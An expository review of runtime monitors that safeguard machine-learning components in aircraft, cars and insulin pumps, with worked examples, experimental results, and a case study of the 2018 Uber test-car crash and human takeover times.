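An ODD monitor compares sensor readings with written limits. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) built one for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. An onboard network was used to detect people on the landing site. The monitor accepted the network's output only while the drone was inside a permitted area, 20 to 50 m above the ground and flying at up to 10 m/s, with its camera within 10 degrees of vertical. People cover fewer pixels from higher up, speed can blur the image, and tilting the camera changes how a person looks.

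Engineers can verify rules like these as they would ordinary software, but the rules cannot detect a problem that the chosen sensors do not measure. On one test flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera vertical, so its height, speed and camera angle were all within limits.

### OOD monitors: limits on image properties

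Torens and colleagues added an OOD monitor for such cases. It reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

- brightness, the average grey level
- saturation, the average strength of the colours
- entropy, a measure of how varied the grey levels are
- edges, the share of pixels where an edge-detecting filter responds strongly

Entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), where *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey level *i*. It is 0 for an image with a single grey level and 8 for one that uses all 256 grey levels equally, so dividing by 8 puts it on the scale from 0 to 1. Low entropy usually means low contrast, as in haze.

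Dario and colleagues adapted this monitor for runway images. For each property, they fitted a curve to the values in the training images and set limits that exclude the most extreme values, for instance the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four values is outside its limits. If nearly all the training images had a brightness between 0.35 and 0.60, the monitor would reject an image with a brightness of 0.72 even if the runway were clearly visible.

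Checking each property separately misses odd combinations, such as an image that is fairly bright and fairly colourless when the training images were one or the other but never both. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the average while accounting for how the properties vary together.

All four numbers describe an image's form but little of its content. An image of an overturned truck on a sunny road, one of Ferreira and colleagues' examples, may have ordinary brightness and contrast. A monitor has to interpret the scene to detect the truck, which brings back the original difficulty.

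### OMS monitors: boxes around internal signals

Dario and colleagues used box abstraction for their OMS monitor. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling developed the method in *Outside the Box* (2019) for networks that classify images. Such a network processes an image in layers of neurons, and each neuron produces a number. In layers near the output, images of the same class tend to produce similar numbers. The monitor learns the normal range of these numbers and raises an alarm when a new image produces numbers outside it.

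Building the monitor takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the training images and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. Record the numbers that each image produces at a chosen layer.
3. Group the records for each class into clusters.
4. Store the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster. These limits define a box.

In Henzinger and colleagues' example, the layer has two neurons and each class has one cluster. Five images of one class produce the pairs (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box for that class runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. The other class's box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second.

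Suppose the network assigns a new image to the first class. The monitor accepts the image if it produces (0.03, 0.35) but rejects it if it produces (0.20, 0.40), because that point is outside the box. The monitor would also reject (0.40, 0.48), which images of the other class normally produce.

The check is fast because it only compares each number with two limits. The monitor never rejects an image that helped to build it, and adding training images can only enlarge the boxes. Larger boxes reduce false alarms but can also contain more errors, which the monitor then accepts. Clustering helps by replacing one large box with several tighter ones. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a more tolerant version that raises an alarm only when more than a set number of neurons leave their ranges. *BAM* (2024) extends the method, without retraining, to object detectors, which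 locate objects as well as name them.

### Confidence scores

A simpler OMS monitor uses the network's confidence. A classifier gives each class a raw score, and the softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the top class a share of about 98%, while scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 give it only 51%. A monitor with an 80% threshold would accept the first answer and reject the second.

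Monitors can use softmax shares to detect unfamiliar inputs because these inputs can produce more evenly spread shares, as *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) explains. However, softmax discards the overall size of the scores. Scores of 15, 11 and 10 give the same shares as 5, 1 and 0, so some methods use the raw scores instead.

Henzinger and colleagues object that nobody trains an ordinary network to lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs. If a driving network has no class for dogs, it must label a dog as something else, possibly with high confidence.

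### Conformal prediction: a stated error rate

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a range or set of answers with a known error rate. Suppose the developers of the insulin model set aside 99 past forecasts that played no part in its training, and record how far each was from the measured glucose. They decide to accept an error rate α of 10%. The method then takes the *k*-th smallest of the *n* = 99 errors, where

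*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th smallest error is 22 mg/dL, a forecast of 190 becomes a range from 168 to 212. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the lower end of the range falls below 70.

The range will contain the actual value with a probability of at least 90% if the new forecast's error and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This proof does not depend on how the model works or how its errors are distributed.

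Researchers call this probability "coverage", but it is not the same as a monitor's coverage of hazards. "Containment" is a less confusing name.

Exchangeability is a demanding condition. It fails if the patient falls ill or changes sensors, because the new errors no longer resemble the old ones. It also fails if errors come in runs, as they easily can with a forecast every five minutes.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only on average. If quiet hours made up four-fifths of the day, and ranges contained the actual value 95% of the time in those hours and 70% of the time after meals, the average would still be 90%. A guarantee for each input is impossible with finite data without further assumptions, as Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*.

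Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied the method to two runway detectors. Both scored above 96% on a standard accuracy measure, which rewards a large overlap between the predicted and true boxes. But the next stage of the landing system has to find the runway's corners, so the box must enclose the whole runway. When the team added this requirement, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%.

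They then used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes. A box can fall short on any of its four sides, so they divided the permitted 30% error rate into 7.5% per side. The enlarged boxes were 11% to 16% bigger in linear size and enclosed the runway in 74% to 77% of cases, exceeding the 70% target. The stricter scores rose to between 53% and 57%. But a 70% target allows three failures in ten, which is far too many for a landing system, and a higher target would require larger boxes.

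### Learned Markov models: predicting a violation

The monitors described so far judge the current input or answer, while others try to predict what will happen next. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts an autonomous ship's next state and checks whether that state would be out of distribution. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, estimate the probability that the system will break a safety rule within a set number of steps.

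One example is an aircraft landing while vehicles move around on the ground. The hidden Markov model for this example has three parts: the possible states (where the aircraft and vehicles really are), the probability of moving from one state to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The monitor receives only the readings and uses them to work out how likely each state is, and from that how likely a collision is.

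Nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so Skurka and colleagues learn a range for each one from simulated runs. The monitor then reports the highest risk that the ranges allow.

Suppose a truck is waiting beside the runway, and the chance that it drives onto the runway in any one step is between 10% and 30%. The camera is right 90% of the time. One step later, it reports that the runway is empty. If the true chance is 10%, there is a 1.2% probability that the truck is on the runway despite the report, and about an 11% probability that it will be there after one more step. If the true chance is 30%, the probabilities are 4.5% and 33%, and the monitor reports the 33%.

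More data narrows the probability ranges, and the learning software collects extra runs where the estimated risk is most uncertain. Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge on the true probabilities if the model contains the right states.

They compared their monitor with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities but receives the same noisy readings. On all but the largest benchmarks, their monitor missed fewer violations than the ideal one at every alarm threshold, because it overestimates risk. The one exception was a board-game simulation in which they withheld some of the state variables. Models that learned a single value for each probability did worse. On one benchmark with two robots, such a model underestimated the risk in almost half the test sequences. A regression model and a conformal monitor, which learn from the readings without a model of the system, were also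 less accurate, though the conformal monitor was designed for systems without random behaviour.

The method becomes harder to use as the system grows. With 10,760 states, every monitor tested was far from the ideal, and with 21,520 states the learning did not finish within 12 hours. Someone also has to decide which states to include. For an insulin pump, the states would have to cover unannounced meals, exercise and illness.

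### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor from each of their three families on their runway-detection network, which draws a box around the runway. Their ODD monitor checked six quantities that describe the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, and its roll could not exceed 10 degrees. About 36% of the images supplied for training fell outside these limits, so the team removed them.

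The 2,212 test images showed 79 new runways. An answer counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least 70% of the total area they covered. A box of the right size would fail if it were off to one side by about 18% of its width. By this standard, the network's error rate was 20.2%.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were errors |
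|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The last column is the safety gain divided by the sum of the safety gain and the availability cost. The baseline for comparison is the network's error rate, because if a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of the rejected images would be errors. The ODD and OOD monitors did only slightly better than random rejection. The OOD monitor rejected 19.1% of the images and achieved a safety gain of 0.041, while random rejection at the same rate would achieve about 0.039. The OMS monitor caught nearly as many errors at less than half the availability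 cost.

With all three monitors, the system caught about 48% of the network's errors, or about 215 of 447. It also rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly, or nearly 690. As shares of all images, the caught errors were 0.097 out of a possible 0.202, and the rejected correct answers were 0.311 out of 0.798.

The three monitors' separate safety gains add up to 0.127, but their joint gain was 0.097 because some errors set off more than one monitor. Dario and colleagues see the joint gain as evidence that the monitors complement each other. Each monitor does catch errors that the others miss, but so would monitors that rejected images at random. Three monitors with the same individual detection rates that caught errors independently of one another would together catch 51% of errors, slightly more than the 48% caught in the experiment.

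Dario and colleagues conclude that, with these monitors, the system is not yet available enough for safety-critical use. One way to keep it available more often is to respond to an alarm with something milder than rejection. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway using one of two neural networks. One network has a slight bias when the aircraft is to one side of the centre line, and the other is less accurate when the aircraft is far to the opposite side. If the active network stops meeting its requirements, the monitor checks whether the other would do better and, if so, switches to it. The monitor uses a trusted fallback only when neither network is good enough.

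### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels of severity. These changes did not affect the recorded positions, so the ODD monitor had nothing to detect. The table shows six of the fifteen results.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | OMS: safety gain | OMS: availability cost |
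|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur, mild | 0.246 | 0.073 | 0.267 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
| Fog, medium | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.587 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Brightness, severe | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Noise, severe | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The OMS monitor had been the better choice on the unaltered images, but the OOD monitor caught far more errors on most of the corrupted ones, largely by rejecting nearly everything. In seven of the fifteen conditions, it rejected at least 98% of the images. This is sensible under severe noise, when the network is wrong four times out of five, but under mild noise it meant discarding almost all of the 68% of images on which the network was still correct. Dario and colleagues accept these rejections on the grounds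 that such corruptions are rare. The ODD they wrote for the system also excludes fog, though their ODD monitor could not check for it because the dataset has no weather records.

Frosted blur is the exception. At medium severity, the two monitors caught about the same number of errors, and even together they missed 0.275 of a possible 0.386. Evidently this kind of blur can do a lot of harm while keeping the four image properties within their limits.

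The OMS monitor's low safety gain understates how poorly it did under noise. Under severe noise, the network made errors on 82% of all images but on only 36% of those the monitor rejected, so random rejection would have done better. One possible reason is that this monitor examines the signals behind each box the network draws, and if noise makes the network miss the runway altogether, there may be no box to examine. Dario and colleagues offer the more general explanation that an OMS monitor relies on the same internal signals that the corruption disturbs. They recommend running an OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then using the OMS monitor to judge the rest.

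### Monitors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, might recognise a dangerous scene even when the brightness, contrast and position are all normal. Marques and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator by drawing the car's planned path on its front camera view and asking a model whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision.

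The models Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the unsafe paths in their own answers on 15,321 images from scenarios kept out of the calibration data. Marques and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the internal signals that each model produces just before it answers, and calibrated the result with conformal prediction. They calibrated safe and unsafe cases separately and gave more weight to past scenes that resembled the current one. The share of unsafe paths flagged rose to 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 88.4% for Cosmos-Reason2-8B, close to the target of 90%.

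Calibrating safe and unsafe cases separately was important because unsafe cases were the minority. With one threshold for both, the safe cases dominated the average, so the Qwen monitor flagged only 70.9% of the unsafe paths.

The improvement came with many false alarms. The calibrated Qwen monitor also flagged 51.8% of the safe paths. Because about 16% of the test images showed an unsafe path, about three in four of its alarms were false. On ordinary roads, where danger is much rarer, a larger share of alarms would be false. The formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these results, because successive video frames resemble one another and the test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios.

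Other researchers use similar monitors for robots that a single model controls from camera images and spoken or written instructions. In one set-up in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a vision-language model uses the robot's task and a series of recent images to detect whether the robot is failing at that moment. A single detection marks the whole attempt as a failure, so even rare false alarms add up. If each of 100 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a successful attempt would have a 63% chance of being marked as a failure.

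According to *Progress Probes P²* (2026), this kind of monitor should separate failures from successes reliably and early. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis can itself lead to a collision, and it describes a lighter monitor that responds in under 100 milliseconds. If a large model took one second to answer, a car at 20 m/s would travel 20 m in that time.

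### What current benchmarks measure

Much of the evidence for OOD detectors comes from standard benchmarks. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark in which researchers train a network on one collection of images and then mix in images from others. "Near" sets contain similar but unseen kinds of object, while "far" sets contain much more different images, such as handwritten digits for a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) applies this approach to object detectors and adds a "farther" level.

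A common score is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Such tests are easy to repeat and make it easy to compare many detectors, but they measure how well a detector recognises where an image came from, which is a poor guide to whether the model got it wrong. On images with mild noise, Dario and colleagues' OOD monitor would do very well at recognising altered images, since it rejected 99.8% of them, but the runway network had read about two-thirds of those images correctly.

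## The case for human supervision and monitors fitted to the user

Suppose someone with an automated insulin pump eats a sandwich and forgets to enter it. The sensor reads correctly, and glucose rises as it does after any meal. The algorithm computes a reasonable dose for a person who has not eaten, and the pump delivers it correctly. No component has failed and no input looks unusual, but the patient's glucose stays high for hours because the pump never gave the mealtime dose.

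Ngabonziza and colleagues use cases like this to argue that assurance must cover how people use a system. A user can cause an operational deviation even without making a mistake. A companion paper, *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026), describes a person who announces a meal, takes the dose the pump's calculator recommends, and then exercises hard. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so a dose that was correct for the meal becomes an overdose.

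The user also knows about things the pump has no data on, such as a late lunch or an upcoming run, and can do things the pump cannot. Supporters of this view therefore want engineers to model the user as well as the machine, and to make sure someone can intervene.

Developers often neglect the first of these tasks. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstration projects from one research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, in fields such as healthcare, driving, shipping and mining. Only one project, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, applied a method for understanding the wider work system. Its researchers used interviews and observation to study the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings that the AI would join.

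Another project called its framework human-centred because it predicted how drivers would take over from an automated car. Preston and colleagues consider that too narrow because it leaves out the rest of the work system. Their review is evidence of neglect, but it doesn't measure how much harm the neglect causes, since it counts the methods projects used and not the accidents that followed.

### Five trade-offs

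Ngabonziza and colleagues propose five trade-offs for designers of a system that detects operational deviations. The table applies each one to insulin delivery.

| Trade-off | How it could arise in insulin delivery |
|---|---|
| Privacy and personalisation | Location and calendar data could help predict meals, but the user may not want to share them. |
| Generalisation and personalisation | A model of one patient can learn that patient's habits, but it needs frequent updates and may fail when the habits change. |
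| Data privacy and model efficiency | Adding noise to records protects patients but can make the model less accurate. |
| Complexity and transparency | A large network may detect more missed meals, but nobody may be able to explain its alarms. |
| Autonomy and human oversight | An automatic dose is faster, but the user may know that the meal was a treatment for low glucose. |

The last example shows why oversight can matter for safety. The rise in glucose after such a treatment can look like a missed meal, and a system that automatically dosed for it could cause another low.

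The list helps a designer see what a choice may sacrifice, but it doesn't rank designs. Ngabonziza and colleagues give no unit or weight for any of the five, so two engineers could apply the list to the same pair of designs and reach opposite conclusions. They announce a framework for evaluating different safety and security strategies, but they test only one kind of detector. They do not compare it with a backup controller or a command filter, or test it against an attack.

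### An alarm based on the user's own records

The proposed detection system learns a model from records of normal operation. Engineers use statistics and their knowledge of the system to set a threshold for abnormal behaviour. During operation, a monitor compares incoming data with the model and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds the threshold, so that someone can intervene.

Many anomaly detectors work this way, but here the monitor can compare a person's readings with their own history. For example, a rise of 40 mg/dL before breakfast may be routine for a patient whose glucose climbs every morning, but a strong sign of an unannounced snack for another. A threshold set for the average patient would give the first too many alarms or miss the second's snack. Personal records are useful only if they are accurate, and according to the companion paper, users of some health monitors may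 falsify their own data.

The design does not specify who should respond to the alarm, how quickly, or what should happen if nobody does. Without that information, an engineer can estimate the monitor's recall but not its coverage.

### The missed-meal test

Ngabonziza and colleagues tested the idea on data from an earlier study of automated insulin delivery. Five of the twelve patients who completed that study had enough recorded snacks to use. These snacks stood in for missed meals because the patients had eaten them without taking a mealtime dose.

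For each snack, the team took the glucose and insulin data from 30 minutes before to two hours after. The comparison data came from the next two and a half hours, when the patient had presumably not eaten again. The team turned the data into greyscale images in which each pixel relates a glucose reading to an insulin reading. The pixel values come from the ratio of the area under the insulin curve to the area under the glucose curve. This ratio should differ after an unannounced snack, because glucose rises without the usual insulin dose.

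They then trained a small image-recognition network for each patient to distinguish snack images from no-snack images. Each patient had equal numbers of the two.

| Patient | Snacks | Images per class | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 310 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 11 | 290 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 18 | 530 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 7 | 210 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 8 | 215 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

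The classes are balanced, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The networks did better for all five patients but still misclassified between 31% and 40% of the images.

The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Random guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.5 here, but a monitor that always raised an alarm would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 score of 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. All five networks scored lower than that, so their F1 scores are not evidence of useful detection.

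Even the accuracy figures are less certain than 1,555 images per class suggest. The images came from only 55 snacks, about 28 images each, and images of the same snack are likely to look alike. If images of the same snack were in both the training and test sets, the network could score well by recognising snacks it was trained on. Ngabonziza and colleagues do not report keeping all images of a snack in the same set.

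Patient 4 had the highest accuracy but only seven snacks, which gives 14 separate periods of data. If the team had set aside 30% of those periods for testing, the test set would have had about four periods, each accounting for about 25 percentage points of the accuracy.

The balanced classes also make the task easier than real use. Suppose one period in ten contains an unannounced snack, and the network is right 64% of the time in both classes. In 1,000 periods, it would catch 64 of 100 snacks and raise 324 false alarms, so about five in six alarms would be false. An alarm could also come too late. If the network needs the full two hours of data after a snack, much of the rise in glucose will already have happened.

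The test also can't show how much personalisation helps, because the team didn't compare the personalised models with a single model trained on all five patients. The team tried another type of image network, a vision transformer, but it did no better for any patient.

### Physical models and unknown unknowns

Ngabonziza and colleagues say they want to detect "unknown unknowns", situations nobody anticipated during design. A network trained on examples of snacks is a poor test of this, because someone has already identified and labelled the deviation.

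Related work from the same group is closer to the aim. In a 2023 conference paper, Maity, Banerjee and Gupta proposed detecting unknown unknowns with physics-guided models, which build known physical laws into a model learned from data. Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta define a system as operationally safe when its behaviour in the field conforms to the behaviour certified as safe. A monitor can check for this without a list of everything that might go wrong.

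A standard model of glucose, which Ngabonziza and colleagues use to derive their images, shows how this could work:

d*g*/d*t* = −(*p* + *x*)*g* + *pB* + *r*/*v*

Here *g* is the patient's glucose and *B* is its resting level. The constant *p* describes how quickly glucose returns to that level without extra insulin, and *x* is the current effect of insulin. Food adds glucose to the blood at a rate of *r* per kilogram of body weight, and *v* is the volume per kilogram through which it spreads.

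Suppose a patient has *g* = 150 mg/dL, *B* = 110 mg/dL, *p* = 0.01 per minute and *x* = 0.004 per minute. If the patient has not eaten, *r* is zero and glucose should change by −0.014 × 150 + 0.01 × 110 = −1 mg/dL per minute, but the sensor shows it rising by 2 mg/dL per minute. If food explains the difference of 3 mg/dL per minute and *v* is 1.6 dL/kg, glucose is entering the blood at 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 mg/kg per minute. For a 70 kg person, that is about 10 g in half an hour, a plausible amount for a snack.

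Glucose could also be higher than the model predicts because a blocked infusion site is keeping the insulin that the pump records from reaching the body. The monitor could detect that something was wrong without identifying the cause. The user would still have to find it, because an unrecorded meal may call for insulin, while a blocked site needs replacing.

The companion paper also proposes modelling the user's behaviour. If a person eats 21 meals a week and may or may not exercise after each one, there are more than two million possible weeks, too many to simulate for every patient. Engineers can use a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each action following another, to identify the most likely sequences. If the patient often runs after dinner but never after breakfast, they can start by simulating a run after dinner. This makes testing more relevant to the individual, but it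 gives low priority to rare combinations, which conventional testing also tends to miss.

### How quickly a person can take over

A human backup must notice the problem, understand it and act in time. Researchers have studied this most closely in cars that drive themselves under some conditions and ask the driver to take over in others. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

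Liang and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases that found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from another 1,143 cases reported by four car manufacturers. They take the gap as a sign that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Test drivers who expect problems may also respond faster than ordinary motorists.

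The table shows what these times would mean for a car at 20 m/s that needs 40 m to brake to a stop.

| Who or what responds | Delay | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic switch | 0.1 s | 2 m | 42 m |
| Driver, average in manufacturers' reports | 1.14 s | 23 m | 63 m |
| Driver, average in the meta-analysis | 2.72 s | 54 m | 94 m |
| Driver, slowest study mean | 19.79 s | 396 m | 436 m |

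Average takeover times are a poor basis for design because a minority of drivers take much longer. Researchers have often given distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. Two studies in the review raise doubts about whether that is enough, one because drivers still understood the situation poorly.

Liang and colleagues compared recommended time limits with measured takeover times. On average, drivers responded in 2.65 seconds, and the recommended limits left them another 6 seconds to complete the manoeuvre. At 20 m/s, the car would have to recognise the problem about 173 m in advance.

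A much earlier warning is not always better, because drivers may see no danger and treat the takeover request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a safety buffer. Such a system would be another monitor fitted to the user, but it needs a reliable prediction before the emergency begins.

Many drivers take over without a request from the system. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars with driver assistance that controls speed and steering while the driver supervises. They excluded planned manoeuvres such as turns, which left 6,206 takeovers. In these, drivers who braked or steered usually did so before the system disengaged (65.6% of cases), which suggests that attentive drivers often notice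 problems for themselves.

The danger continued after drivers took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision, calculated from the gap and the closing speed, was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou conclude that the car should keep assessing the risk while the driver's braking takes effect.

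These data come only from occasions when a driver took over. They cannot show how often a driver should have intervened but didn't, so they give no estimate of human recall.

### Staying attentive when little goes wrong

A supervisor may wait hours for an event that needs a response. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, people watched a simulated radar display for rare signals. Their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause after more than 75 years. One theory is that arousal falls, and another is that mental resources are depleted.

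The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline in vigilance is largely a product of artificial laboratory tasks. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites contrary evidence from realistic settings, including studies of automated driving in which drivers became worse at detecting critical events over time.

People check a system less carefully when it rarely fails, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. A more reliable primary controller may therefore have a less reliable human backup. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would then underestimate how often both fail.

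### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

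| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 s | The software classifies her as an unknown object again and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second. |
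| About 1 s | The operator looks back at the road. |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds, and the software starts a plan to slow the car gradually. |
| 0.02 s | The operator begins to steer, with the car travelling at 39 mph. |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the woman's earlier movements, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

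Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the software gave no warning when the delay began. The delay reduced how much false alarms interrupted driving, but it left the hazard to a person who might not know about it.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds falls within that range, but those drivers had received a request to take over. This operator would have had to recognise the danger unaided.

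The NTSB reported that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted an emergency braking system that switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars could interfere with each other. Uber's software would not brake hard if that could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it. The companion paper by Ngabonziza and colleagues gives a different account, attributing to the NTSB the finding that the backup driver did not configure the car for automatic braking.

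In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but they still suggest that an independent automatic backup could have helped when the human backup failed.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one.

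After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed cameras that act as a monitor for the human backup, raising an alarm when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking active and gradually removed the one-second delay.

Such monitors can fail to detect inattention. Train drivers have long used devices that make them press a pedal or acknowledge a signal to show they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) describes how drivers learn to respond automatically, even when they are no longer fully aware of their surroundings. An eye-tracking camera's check is harder to pass out of habit, but a driver can still look at the road without thinking about it.

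### Insulin delivery without meal announcements

Insulin users usually have more time to respond than drivers. They can also use a controller that does not need them to announce meals. The open-source OpenAPS algorithm responds to an unexpected rise in glucose with frequent small doses and reduces the background insulin to compensate.

*Fully closed-loop systems* describes two trials of this approach in type 1 diabetes. In the first, 16 adolescents at a residential camp spent three days in each of three modes: entering carbohydrates, giving a rough description of each meal, and announcing nothing. Their glucose was in the target range about 80% to 83% of the time in all three. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference between the modes.

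The CLOSE-IT trial followed adults at home for longer. Participants announced meals for 12 weeks, then either continued or stopped announcing them for the next 12 weeks. Those who stopped spent 66% of the time in range, compared with 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better, so stopping met the trial's criterion for being no worse than continuing.

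This is much stronger evidence than the image test, because it comes from glucose measurements in patients and includes the system's response. But the participants were using an algorithm designed to handle unannounced meals. Someone who forgets to announce lunch has less protection if their system relies on announcements. Commercial systems have performed poorly in small trials of unannounced meals, and regulators had not cleared any for this use when the review appeared in January 2026. A reliable missed-meal detector would still be valuable to people who use those systems.

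Results in simulation are better. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) describes a controller with a mathematical safety guarantee, tested on 100 virtual patients over three days. Their glucose stayed in range 100% of the time, even though meals could be up to an hour early or late and differ by up to 20 g of carbohydrate. The CLOSE-IT participants were in range 66% of the time. The two tests used different algorithms and conditions, so the gap does not measure the simulation's error. However, real patients also have sensor faults, blocked infusion sites and illnesses.

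Automation can also help with unannounced exercise. In *Closed-loop glucose control in young people with type 1 diabetes*, participants spent 84.1% of the time in range with automated delivery and 68.7% with conventional pump treatment. Because the comparison was with conventional treatment, the trial does not show how much protection people lose by failing to announce exercise.

Full automation has also worked in a group with type 2 diabetes, in which the body usually still makes some insulin. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* reports a trial of 26 adults on dialysis. They spent 52.8% of the time in the trial's target glucose range with the automated system and 37.7% with standard treatment.

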